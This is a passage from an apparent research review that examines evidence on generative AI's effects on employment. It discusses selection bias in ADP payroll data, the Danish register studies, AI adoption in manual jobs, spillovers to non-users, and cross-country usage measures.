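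Many people still quote a different figure, a 16% relative fall, from an earlier version of the paper with data to September 2025. That estimate compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm in the same month, so a software company's hiring freeze in a bad year would not count as an effect of AI. This is no longer the main estimate in the newest version, and the within-firm result has become less certain. The researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in some missing titles. Under the first version's sample rules, the estimated fall for the most exposed group was about 11%, but the same rules give about 5% on the new data. A gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if AI had no effect. The estimate for the second most exposed group remained at about 12%.

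The 19% figure depends on fewer modelling choices, but it reflects anything else that happened to the firms that employ exposed young people. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version, the three researchers accept that the sensitivity of the within-firm estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. They had reported in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the within-firm decline became significant only in 2024, so at least part of the earlier fall probably had other causes.

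The paper also reports that the losses are concentrated in occupations where Claude's users mostly hand tasks over completely. That would be good evidence that AI is responsible, but the measure of how people use AI comes from Claude's logs, so it has the same coverage and labelling problems as all log-based scores.

### Which firms are in the sample

Employers choose whether to use the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson explains in *How representative is ADP employment data?* that firms that outsource their payroll are probably more profitable than others, and that ADP's clients tend to grow faster. ADP's clients are also larger than average and more concentrated in manufacturing and the Northeast. ADP corrects for this in its monthly national jobs report by reweighting its figures by industry, state and firm size to match an official count that covers more than 95% of American employment.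 It also adjusts the growth rates.

The *Canaries* study follows a fixed set of firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which updates the results monthly, describes a similar sample of 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. These firms make up fewer than one in 20 of ADP's clients and average about 180 workers each. The sample leaves out part-time staff, firms that opened or closed during the period, and firms that changed payroll provider. Very few of the firms have fewer than 10 employees.

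Employment in the sample of surviving firms grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all American nonfarm payrolls. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, employment fell by 3.7%. Faster growth alone need not distort the gap between exposed and less exposed workers, because it could raise employment in both groups equally. A bias would arise if young people with exposed skills had moved to employers outside the sample. For example, a graduate joining an eight-person start-up instead of a large insurer would count as a lost job in these data, although the economy had not lost one. The gap looks similar when firms can enter and leave, which is some reassurance, but even that sample contains only ADP's clients.

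Missing job titles cause a smaller problem. ADP has no title for about 30% of workers, so the researchers filled gaps from each person's earlier or later records. With that correction, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 12%. It fell by 8% without the correction, and by 7% when they used only earlier records. Employment fell under all three methods, but the decline was about 50% larger with the preferred method than without the correction.

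### The same comparison in a national survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation with the American Community Survey to find out how far the result applies to the whole country. In ADP's records, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024. In the national survey the gap was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error from 5.5 points less growth to 1.1 points more. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, left the gap almost unchanged at 1.9 points.

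The table splits this comparison by sector. A negative gap means employment of young workers grew less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones.

| Sector | Share of young workers, national survey | Share, ADP sample | Gap in points, national survey | Gap in points, ADP sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | 21.5% | 34.0% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
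| Goods-producing industries | 19.5% | 22.9% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

The mix of sectors explains little of the discrepancy, even though the ADP sample has too many young people in professional services and finance, where the gap is largest. Weighting the five ADP sector gaps by the sample's own sector shares gives an average of 12.6 points, and weighting them by the national shares gives 10.9. This suggests that reweighting by sector would remove less than a fifth of the discrepancy, though the calculation is rough because the sector gaps do not add up exactly to the overall one.

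Most of the discrepancy is within sectors, especially education, health and public administration. In the national survey, young people's employment in these sectors grew strongly in exposed jobs and shrank in the least exposed ones, while in ADP's records it grew in both. One possible reason is that ADP has few public employers. Public administration accounts for only 1.5% of jobs in the *Canaries* sample, while governments provided 14.2% of all nonfarm payroll jobs in August 2025, according to Pew Research Center. The figures are not fully comparable, because the government figure includes public school teachers, but a young administrator in a city government or a state university is unlikely to be in the sample. Reweighting by sector would not correct for this if private hospitals and schools hire differently from public ones.

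The Census Bureau advises against comparing the survey's totals across years because it changed the population estimates behind the 2024 figures, mainly due to a new method for counting migrants. When the researchers counted respondents without weights, the national gap grew from 2.2 points to 4.7. The change in method could therefore account for about a fifth of the difference between the sources.

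The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, although the survey's margin of error there ranges from 7 to 35 points. Young people probably lost ground in exposed office jobs nationally, but the ADP figure is probably too large for young workers as a whole.

### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Even a perfectly representative sample would not show what caused the decline. In a longer panel of firms that starts in 2018, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed jobs by the middle of 2020, because office work held up better during the pandemic. They have since lost about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those reversed the pandemic gain, and by November 2022 the exposed group was back near its 2018 and 2019 level. The other 17 points were lost after that.

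Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the change was not a simple rebound, because it continued after the gap returned to normal. But the exposed jobs were already losing ground when ChatGPT appeared, so something other than AI must have started the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Frank and others, which found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT's release, and *Looking for the Ladder* by Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), which examines the 16% claim and also finds that exposed and unexposed jobs diverged early.

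Rising interest rates are one possible explanation for the gap, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using estimates of how much each occupation's employment responds to interest rates. Exposed occupations were less sensitive on average, and adjusting for sensitivity reduced the gap in the long panel only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The test is limited because the estimates come from interest rate changes before 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that make things, such as construction. They may miss how the 2022 rises affected software firms and other office employers.

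Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation makes more difference. It halved the 17.9-point gap to 9.1 points, which was only marginally significant. In the panel that starts in 2021, the gap shrank from 19.3 points to 5.9 and was no longer significant. Whether to adjust depends on why graduate jobs declined. If AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If graduates had other troubles, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, leaving education out attributes the resulting decline to AI. The data can't settle this because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so there are no little-exposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones.

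### Online CVs and job adverts

Two other private sources are not limited to one payroll company's clients. Revelio Labs assembles career histories from profiles on professional networking sites, and Lightcast collects job adverts from the web. Both include firms of every size, but they cover some occupations much better than others. A marketing analyst has good reason to keep a profile up to date, while a kitchen porter or a roofer may find work through a phone call and appear in neither source. Profiles are also self-reported, so they contain little information about people who have failed to find a first job.

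An advert shows only that an employer was willing to consider applicants. One advert can stand for several vacancies, or for none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more adverts for jobs they are less intent on filling. If so, advert counts would increasingly overstate hiring, and a study that relied on them could miss a real decline.

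Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger combined CVs and job adverts to study individual firms. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in exposed occupations, and adverts for junior jobs increasingly left out the tasks that AI can do. This change in the adverts is difficult to explain by interest rates and does not appear in payroll records.

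Lambert and Schindler also used Revelio's profiles and job adverts, but reached a different conclusion. They found that the junior share of new hires fell in AI-exposed occupations, but this pattern largely disappeared when they accounted for how easily each occupation's work can be done from home. Remote work may make employers reluctant to hire beginners, who learn less when they rarely see their colleagues.

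Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on ADP's records, and there it was remote work instead that no longer predicted a lower junior share of new hires. With both factors included, the junior share in 2025, relative to 2019, was 1.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of AI exposure and 0.6 points higher for each standard deviation of remote work. They attribute the conflicting results to differences between the samples. If they are right, this is one of the clearest cases of selection bias in the field, although nobody has shown which sample is biased.

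Another possible reason is that "junior" refers to a worker's age in ADP's records but to the seniority of the job in Revelio's. A 38-year-old who retrains as a programmer and takes a junior job would count as junior only in Revelio's. Starting the comparison in 2019 also makes the AI explanation look stronger. In the ADP results, the same measure was 0.6 points lower in 2018 than in 2019, so the decline to 2025 is about 0.9 points when measured from 2018.

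### The Danish registers

Denmark's employment register avoids many of these gaps. Its tax authorities record the monthly earnings, hours and occupation of everyone in a job, including people at tiny firms and public employers. The register does not record AI use, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, teachers, software developers and office clerks, and linked each answer to the register.

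The researchers invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 (22%) replied each time. That response rate would be a serious worry in most surveys, but here the register also describes the people who didn't reply. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), reports that the sample resembled the population in age, sex, experience, earnings and wealth. The researchers also randomly varied the reward for taking part. If keen AI users were more willing to answer, people who replied only for a larger reward should give different results, but the researchers found no sign that willingness to answer affected the results.

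They then used difference-in-differences to compare workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. The effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages are close to zero, and the margins of error exclude average effects larger than 2% two years after the release. Daily users show no effect either. The 2025 version, which followed workers only to June 2024, excluded average effects larger than 1%. For single occupations, it could generally exclude only changes above 6%, so a 5% loss among journalists, for example, might have gone undetected.

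By December 2024, people who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation, often into IT support or office work. The earnings of adopters who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. These workers were too few to change the average, and early adopters may also be people who change jobs readily.

These results cover people with jobs, but the American concern is about young people who were never hired, so Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at workplaces. They found the same fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce employment or hire fewer young people relative to workplaces that did not encourage it. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect larger losses where employers encouraged its use.

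This is strong evidence against the simplest account, in which a firm adopts chatbots and stops hiring, but it doesn't rule out an effect of AI. Even where employers didn't promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work, so the comparison is between more and less use. Firms could also stop hiring because they expect AI to improve or because their customers now use it. Comparing adopting firms with other firms misses effects that reach both.

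The disagreement with Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger may come from how each study identifies adopters. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, that study inferred adoption from job adverts seeking generative AI skills, and they doubt that such adverts reveal the use of a general tool like a chatbot. A law firm whose staff all use ChatGPT may never advertise for an AI specialist. Firms that do advertise for one are probably more technical than average and may have been changing their mix of staff anyway, so selection into use can bias comparisons of firms as well as workers.

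### What official American figures can detect

The United States has no public record that combines everyone's age, occupation and employer. Each official source covers only part of this, and most studies that use these sources find little sign that AI has affected employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks the monthly Current Population Survey, found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. A later Yale study that adjusted for existing differences between occupations reached the same conclusion. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, also based on the Current Population Survey, which found that unemployment rose less among workers in more exposed occupations.

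These findings are consistent with *Canaries*, which also found no sign of widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the ADP sample in November 2022, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. If their employment ended up 21 points behind the rest, the shortfall is 0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. That would barely show in a national total. It could also be missing from unemployment figures, because a graduate who stays at university when jobs are scarce does not count as unemployed.

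The Current Population Survey could in principle be used to study young workers separately, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided its sample by age and occupation, the groups were too small to separate a trend from noise. Larger government records have less detail. Tucker, in a Census Bureau working paper, used administrative data that give workers' ages and industries but not their occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, although some of the trends may have begun earlier. Tucker's study avoids the bias of a payroll company's client list, but it assigns the same exposure to everyone in an industry, including a hospital's receptionists and surgeons, which probably blurs any effect.

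### Which disagreements selection bias can explain

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the age group each study looks at. In exposed occupations, the payroll records and the Current Population Survey both show no fall in total employment, but the payroll records and the Danish registers show a fall among young workers. Whether a headline about "AI and jobs" is right can therefore depend on which group it means, even when the data are unbiased.

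According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers exposed to AI in Britain as well as the United States, beginning in 2022. Denmark shows a similar pattern. The Danish and American results conflict only when adopting firms are compared with other firms. Because the two studies also measure adoption differently, this conflict is weak evidence of a difference between Danish and American employers.

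The period covered matters more, because the Danish analysis stops in December 2024 and the American Community Survey comparison in the same year. In ADP's records, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points over 2022–2024 and had widened to about 20 by the middle of 2026. Results that end in 2024 may describe the start of a larger change, and only newer registers would show whether the national figures have moved the same way.

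The arguments over education and interest rates are about method and would remain even if ADP ran every payroll in the country, because occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways that also affect hiring. More complete data might help by adding more cases, such as graduate jobs that AI can't do, but only if such jobs exist.

Selection bias matters most in coverage, where it mainly affects the size of the estimates. The firms in the ADP sample are larger, more stable and more often private than American employers in general, and the fall in AI-exposed jobs for young people is several times as large in that sample as in the national survey. Selection may also explain the dispute over remote work, because people choose whether to post a profile online. Neither problem casts much doubt on the decline in professional services and finance, where the payroll records and the national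 survey give nearly the same estimate. The estimates are least certain for schools, hospitals and government offices, which employ about a quarter of young American workers. For these employers, the two sources differ even on whether exposed jobs are growing more slowly than other jobs.

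## Offline work and people who do not use AI

Most payroll studies measure AI's effect by comparing jobs where AI could do many of the tasks with jobs where it could do few. These studies therefore use cooks, cleaners, drivers and builders to estimate what would have happened without AI. That works only if AI doesn't affect these workers, but some manual workers already use AI a good deal, and people who never use it can gain or lose because others do.

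### AI use in manual, care and service jobs

In the Real-Time Population Survey, adoption of generative AI is lowest in offline work. Over the four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues found that 10% of licensed practical nurses used it for their jobs, along with 10% of painters, 11% of fast-food workers and 14% of janitors. Nobody reported using it to drive a truck, collect samples from a patient or present a menu to customers, but the analysis includes tasks with as few as 20 answers. Even if 14% of the people who do a task used AI for it, a random sample of 20 would contain no users about 5% of the time.

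Exposure scores only partly predict who uses AI. Bick and colleagues fitted a line relating each occupation's adoption rate to its exposure score, and the score explained about half of the variation across occupations. The table shows some of the manual and service jobs furthest from the line.

| Occupation | Workers who use generative AI | Rate predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial electrical and electronics repairers | 73% | 34% |
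| Construction equipment operators | 61% | 20% |
| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 56% | 30% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49% | 21% |
| Bank tellers | 18% | 52% |
| Medical secretaries | 17% | 61% |
| Receptionists | 8% | 54% |
| Animal caretakers | 5% | 31% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that workers with more autonomy face fewer barriers to using AI, while confidentiality rules and fixed procedures hold back clerical staff. For example, a driver can ask a chatbot for directions without anyone's permission, but a medical secretary may not be allowed to paste a patient's record into one. This explanation is plausible for drivers and repairers, but less obviously so for laundry workers.

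Some of these gaps are probably noise, because the largest misses in a long list of small samples will include some that are large by chance. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) publishes the same survey's results by quarter. Adoption across all construction and mining occupations was between 30% and 39% in the same four waves. That is far below the 61% for equipment operators but above the 20% that their exposure score predicts, so the true rate for operators may well be higher than predicted, though by less than the table shows. The quarterly figures are also unstable. They fell from 43% in August 2024 to 27% three months later, and it is unlikely that so many builders stopped using AI in that time.

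A survey by the toolmaker DeWalt found much less use, with only 8% of respondents using AI, though 90% expected it to be indispensable within five years, according to *Only 8% of U.S. construction professionals use AI on the job* (2026) from NRCA, the roofing contractors' trade association. Construction Equipment's *AI in Construction* reports that DeWalt surveyed 2,481 Americans in December 2025, 70% of them in the trades and 30% in leadership roles. With that many respondents, chance can't explain the difference between usage rates of 8% and 30% or more.

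Question wording may explain some of the difference between the estimates. A builder who writes quotes with ChatGPT in the evening uses AI for the job, which is what the national survey asks about, but perhaps not on the job. Selection bias may explain more. The national survey's online panelists may be unusually comfortable with software, and this probably matters more among roofers than among accountants, nearly all of whom work at a computer anyway. If so, the survey overstates adoption most in offline jobs, and the true gap between offline and office work is wider than it appears.

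Gallup surveys a random sample of workers, which reduces selection bias. eWeek's *Which Jobs Are Using AI the Most?* reports that in August 2025, 33% of retail workers, 37% of health care workers and 38% of manufacturing workers used AI at work, compared with 76% in technology. Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* reports that by early November the figure for health care was 41%, with 13% of health care workers using AI daily. Across all industries, Gallup found that 49% of workers still never used AI in their role. These figures cover industries rather than occupations, so retail includes head-office analysts and health care includes billing staff.

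Estimates for nurses also vary widely. Becker's cites a Wolters Kluwer Health survey in which 46% of American nurses used generative AI at work, more than four times the rate that Bick and colleagues found among licensed practical nurses. Both figures could be right, since practical nurses have less training than registered nurses and do less of the paperwork that AI helps with. But Wolters Kluwer sells information products to hospitals, so its survey may also have overrepresented nurses who are keen on such products.

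Gallup's sample covers adults who work for organisations (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), which would leave out a self-employed plumber or hairdresser. Farm work is even harder to measure because farming, fishing and forestry occupations make up less than 1% of American employment. A wave of the Real-Time Population Survey, with about 3,500 employed respondents, would include fewer than 35 of these workers.

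O'Brien and Sanders also interviewed a Home Depot worker, Walinski, who said the company had neither asked him to use AI nor tried to stop him. He was not worried about being replaced, because the store depends on human contact. He may be right about the work itself, but AI could still affect his pay or his chances of finding another job, for example if office workers who lost their jobs started applying to the same stores.

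### How AI affects people who do not use it

A spillover is an effect of AI use on people who do not use AI. Because more than half of American workers do not use generative AI for their jobs, a small average spillover could matter as much as a larger effect on users. Spillovers can occur in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

People who don't use AI may lose work to those who do. For example, a translator who edits machine drafts can charge less than one who translates by hand. Studies of freelance platforms are consistent with this, but they generally lack data on which freelancers use AI. It is therefore usually unclear whether a translator lost a contract to a cheaper rival who used a chatbot or because the client used one directly. The best evidence on non-users' earnings comes from Denmark, and it shows little effect up to the end of 2024.

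AI can also change prices and demand. If it makes bookkeeping cheaper, a café owner who has never used a chatbot saves money, and a bookkeeper who works by hand may have to charge less. The café owner might spend the savings on a new kitchen, which would create work for builders. Freelance data show only part of this process, such as the fall in demand for some kinds of writing. None of the employment studies described so far measures consumer prices or tracks how the savings are spent in shops, restaurants or building work, so these studies can't show whether the effects help or harm offline workers.

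Displaced workers may enter other occupations, as some freelance writers did when they moved into programming. In ADP's payroll records, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the others. Some of that rise could come from people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs, or it could all be ordinary growth.

The employment gap between the two groups doesn't measure the change in total employment. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and five who would have become programmers work in restaurants instead. Employment falls by 5% in exposed jobs and rises by 5% in the others, so the gap is 10 points even though the total number of jobs hasn't changed. But if restaurants had a fixed number of vacancies, the five would have taken jobs from other people, and the total would be lower by five.

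Finally, people have to deal with decisions and content that others produce with AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found direct evidence of this in a survey of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Among those who had never used a chatbot at work, 4% reported that chatbots had created new workloads for them. Among teachers who had not used one, 10% did, and most of their extra work was monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. The survey doesn't show whether students who avoid AI learn more or less.

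At workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one, and 12% of those users reported new workloads. If the 4% figure for non-users also held there, about a third of the workers with extra work from AI would be non-users. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because non-users reported more new work where employers promoted chatbots. Even so, a study based on users' conversations would miss a sizeable part of the extra work that AI creates.

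The slower code reviews that Chen and Stratton found at software firms may be another example, though many of the reviewers probably use AI themselves. A job applicant rejected by a screening program is affected by AI without using it, but surveys about people's own AI use don't capture this. The Danish registers would show the applicant's later earnings but not the reason for the rejection. Evidence on automated decisions would therefore have to come from other sources.

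### What comparisons between groups leave out

A comparison between exposed and less exposed workers measures the difference between AI's effects on the two groups, but not either effect separately. If employment in exposed jobs falls by 2 percentage points relative to employment in less exposed jobs, very different situations could produce that result, even if AI caused the whole gap.

| Effect on exposed workers | Effect on less exposed workers | Gap | Average effect if the groups are equal in size | Average effect if a fifth of workers are exposed |
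|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1.4 |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.4 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | +0.6 |

In the top row, everybody loses, perhaps because former office workers compete with cooks and drivers for the same jobs. In the middle row, AI affects only the exposed group. In the bottom row, some workers or spending move to less exposed jobs, which grow as a result. The same gap of 2 points is consistent with a large loss, no change or a gain overall.

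The average effect on all workers follows from a simple formula:

average effect = (share of workers who are exposed × gap) + effect on less exposed workers

A difference-in-differences study estimates the gap between AI's effects on more and less exposed workers, and government statistics give each group's share of the workforce. AI's effect on the less exposed group is still unknown, because it drops out when researchers subtract one group's change from the other's. Humlum and Vestergaard call it the "missing intercept". It can't be read from the less exposed group's own growth, which also reflects interest rates, population and other factors. If employment of cooks rose by 4%, AI might have raised that growth from 3% or lowered it from 5%.

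AI use in manual jobs makes this worse. Construction equipment operators have a low exposure score, so a study would place them in the less exposed group. If AI helps them win more work, the gap between the two groups widens, and the study would report their gain as a loss in exposed jobs.

Some researchers try to protect the comparison group by removing people with links to AI users. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares academics who used generative AI in their writing with similar academics who did not. As a check, the researchers dropped comparison academics who had worked with future users before those users took up AI, and estimated a productivity gain of 81% for 2025. The estimate was 88% when they dropped anyone linked to a user at any point.

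The researchers acknowledge that removing collaborators from the comparison group doesn't put an upper bound on spillovers. It addresses only help or disruption between collaborators, but academics also compete with strangers. If journals have limited space, an extra paper from an AI user may push out one by somebody the user has never met.

### Randomising places as well as people

Measuring spillovers requires comparing untreated people in places where others are treated with people in places where nobody is. One design creates both groups by first drawing at random the share of people to treat in each town, and then drawing at random whom to treat there. The difference in outcomes between untreated people in treated towns and people in untreated towns is the spillover. The difference between treated people and people in untreated towns is the full effect on the treated, including any spillovers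 from other people's treatment.

Randomising the share of people treated in each place matters because places that choose to treat many people may be unusual. For instance, a town might offer a training scheme to more people because its job market is weak, and its untreated residents would then do badly whether or not the scheme harmed them.

In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used this design to study a French job-placement programme. Private agencies gave intensive help to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. A caseworker was supposed to meet each client at least once a week, and the agency received most of its fee only if the client found a lasting job and kept it. The researchers randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to offer the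 help to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, then randomly chose which individuals in each market would be offered it.

After eight months, job seekers who had the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those without it in the same areas. Most of this gap arose because those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas with no programme. The offer made its recipients only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than they would have been without the programme. In the terms of the table above, the gap combines +0.4 and −2.1. An ordinary trial would have measured only the 2.5-point gap and made the programme look like a success. If these estimates are taken at face value, offering help to half of an area's eligible job seekers would have lowered the share of them in stable jobs by 0.85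 points.

These estimates are uncertain. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and the 1.3-point loss in longer fixed-term contracts alone could easily be due to chance. If people were competing for the same jobs, one would expect the spillover to grow with the share treated. It didn't clearly do so, although the study may have been too small to detect this. Only about a third of those with an offer enrolled, which limited the benefits as well.

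Other results fit the idea of displacement better. The losses were larger where graduates competed mainly with one another and where jobs were scarce. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised evaluations, reports that in the most competitive job markets, people in programme areas who were not offered a place were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term employment than people in areas with no programme. It also reports that the advantage of those offered a place had disappeared after 12 months. The study had no data on job seekers outside the programme's target group, such as less educated people, who may also have lost jobs to participants.

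The size of this effect doesn't predict AI's effect, because job counselling mainly helps people compete for existing jobs, while AI can change how much firms produce and how many people they need. Whether one worker's gain is another's loss depends on how far the number of jobs adjusts. In the model Crépon and colleagues use, each additional worker adds less to a firm's output, so firms don't create enough vacancies for everyone who searches harder. In simpler models, firms create enough vacancies and nobody loses out. The study is relevant to AI mainly because it shows that a programme's measured gains can come largely at other people's expense, even in a well-run trial.

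No AI study appears to have randomised the share of people treated in each place. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial that comes fairly close. A lottery gave half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside email, documents and video meetings. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, so the median worker had one close colleague with access, or 11.9% of the people they worked with most.

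The researchers compared workers above and below that median. An offer of Copilot cut weekly email time by 1.4 hours for workers with more licensed colleagues and by 1.2 hours for the others, which is not a significant difference. Documents with several authors were finished about 54 hours sooner in the first group and 18 hours sooner in the second, but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effects differ.

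This is weak evidence about spillovers. The lottery decided which workers received Copilot but not how many of their colleagues did, and teams with many licences may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even above the median, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average, and Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may have missed effects on whole teams.

The comparison shows whether Copilot changes its users' work more when their colleagues also have it, but not whether non-users are better or worse off when their colleagues have it. If Copilot users send longer emails, and each colleague without it spends an extra half hour a week reading them, comparing the two groups would overstate users' time savings by half an hour a week. Estimating the effect on non-users would require similar teams with no licences, and every firm in the trial had some.

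### Non-users at Danish workplaces

The Danish study of workers' earnings makes a similar comparison to the one in France, but without randomisation. Among workers who did not use chatbots, Humlum and Vestergaard compared those whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not. After ChatGPT's release, the two groups fared about the same. If users were taking pay or work from their non-using colleagues, one would expect non-users to do worse at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

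Unlike the French study, this comparison has no untouched group, so it can detect only differences between colleagues who use chatbots more and those who use them less. It would also miss harm to people at other firms, for example if employers that adopted AI took customers from those that did not.

Humlum and Vestergaard offer three further reasons to think that spillovers were small. The 11 occupations they studied kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark after chatbots arrived. Nearly all non-users reported that AI had not affected their earnings. In the researchers' model of the labour market, users affect other workers only if their own employment or pay changes. Neither had changed noticeably, so the model implies that the effect on non-users was negligible too.

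The argument from the model is reasonable for effects that begin with workers' own use of chatbots, but AI can also affect workers who don't use it. If readers started getting their news from chatbots, journalists would lose work whether or not they used AI, and comparing the two groups would not show the loss. The stable 20% share is better evidence about such effects, because a loss across an occupation would reduce it. But growth among software developers could hide a loss among journalists, and an effect that reached the whole economy equally would leave the share unchanged. Workers' own reports add little, since few people know what they would have earned without AI.

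The Danish evidence is fairly strong that chatbots had not noticeably changed the pay of users' close colleagues by December 2024, but much weaker on effects between firms or across the economy. It also covers only office workers and teachers, so it can't show what happened to cooks, cleaners, builders and care workers, who are the least likely to use AI.

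## Countries with little digital data

Many poorer countries have no employment register like Denmark's and seldom run surveys about AI, so comparisons between countries depend mainly on technology companies' records about their own products. These records contain the least data on the poorest countries.

### What the country figures measure

Anthropic's usage index divides each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In 2025 Anthropic reported scores of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so Singapore had about 23 times as many conversations per working-age person as Nigeria. The index counts conversations, not users, so a few heavy users can raise a small country's score. It also can't show overall growth, because every score would stay the same if use doubled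 everywhere.

Income predicts a country's Claude use per person well. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that 1% more GDP per person goes with 0.7% more use per person. If that relationship holds across large differences in income, a country one-tenth as rich would have about a fifth of the use per person (0.1^0.7 ≈ 0.2).

OpenAI ranks countries by the number of messages that personal ChatGPT accounts send per person. Its map shows countries' ranks but not their messages per person, and leaves out countries where the company has too little data or doesn't operate. OpenAI (2026) reports that it also adds random noise to its statistics to protect privacy.

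Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use any of a list of AI products. Its raw material is telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send back to the company. The method, which Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, starts from this formula:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a PC or tablet × adjustment for phones

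The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses web traffic to measure chatbot use. Its article *How people are using GenAI chatbots* divides the number of people who visit the websites of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a month, counting each person once, by the whole population. The average rate across the countries covered rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026.

| Measure | What it counts | What it divides by | Coverage |
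|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage index | Share of Claude conversations | Share of world's working-age population | Countries with enough Claude use |
| OpenAI's ranking | Messages from personal ChatGPT accounts | Population | 144 countries in mid-2026 |
| Microsoft's AI user share | Estimated users of any listed AI product | People aged 15 to 64 | 147 economies |
| OECD estimate | Monthly visitors to three chatbot websites | Whole population | 37 countries |

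The OECD's figures cover 37 countries, most of them rich. None is in Africa, because Senegal, the only African candidate, had too little data. India is the only one of the 37 with GDP per person below $5,000.

Estimates of AI use also depend on who is counted in the denominator. The OECD describes its estimate of 27% for late 2025 as broadly in line with Microsoft's average of 30% for the same countries. But the OECD's denominator includes children and pensioners, who use chatbots less. If about 65% of people are aged 15 to 64, the OECD's estimate implies that close to 40% of that group use AI, well above Microsoft's figure. The two sources rank countries similarly, with a correlation of 0.78, but they differ more on the level of use than the 3-point gap between their published averages.

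A World Bank study by Liu and Wang, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024), divided ChatGPT's web traffic by the number of internet users. Misra and colleagues point out that this measure ranked Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis highest, probably because a few people there used ChatGPT heavily.

### Whether poorer countries are catching up

According to Microsoft figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North (roughly the richer countries) used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South and 18.8% worldwide. The gap of 12.6 percentage points between North and South was wider than the 9.8 points that Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives for the first half of 2025.

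OpenAI reports the opposite trend. In June 2026 it found that the number of weekly ChatGPT users had grown fastest, relative to its starting level, in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In August it concluded that "the adoption gap is closing".

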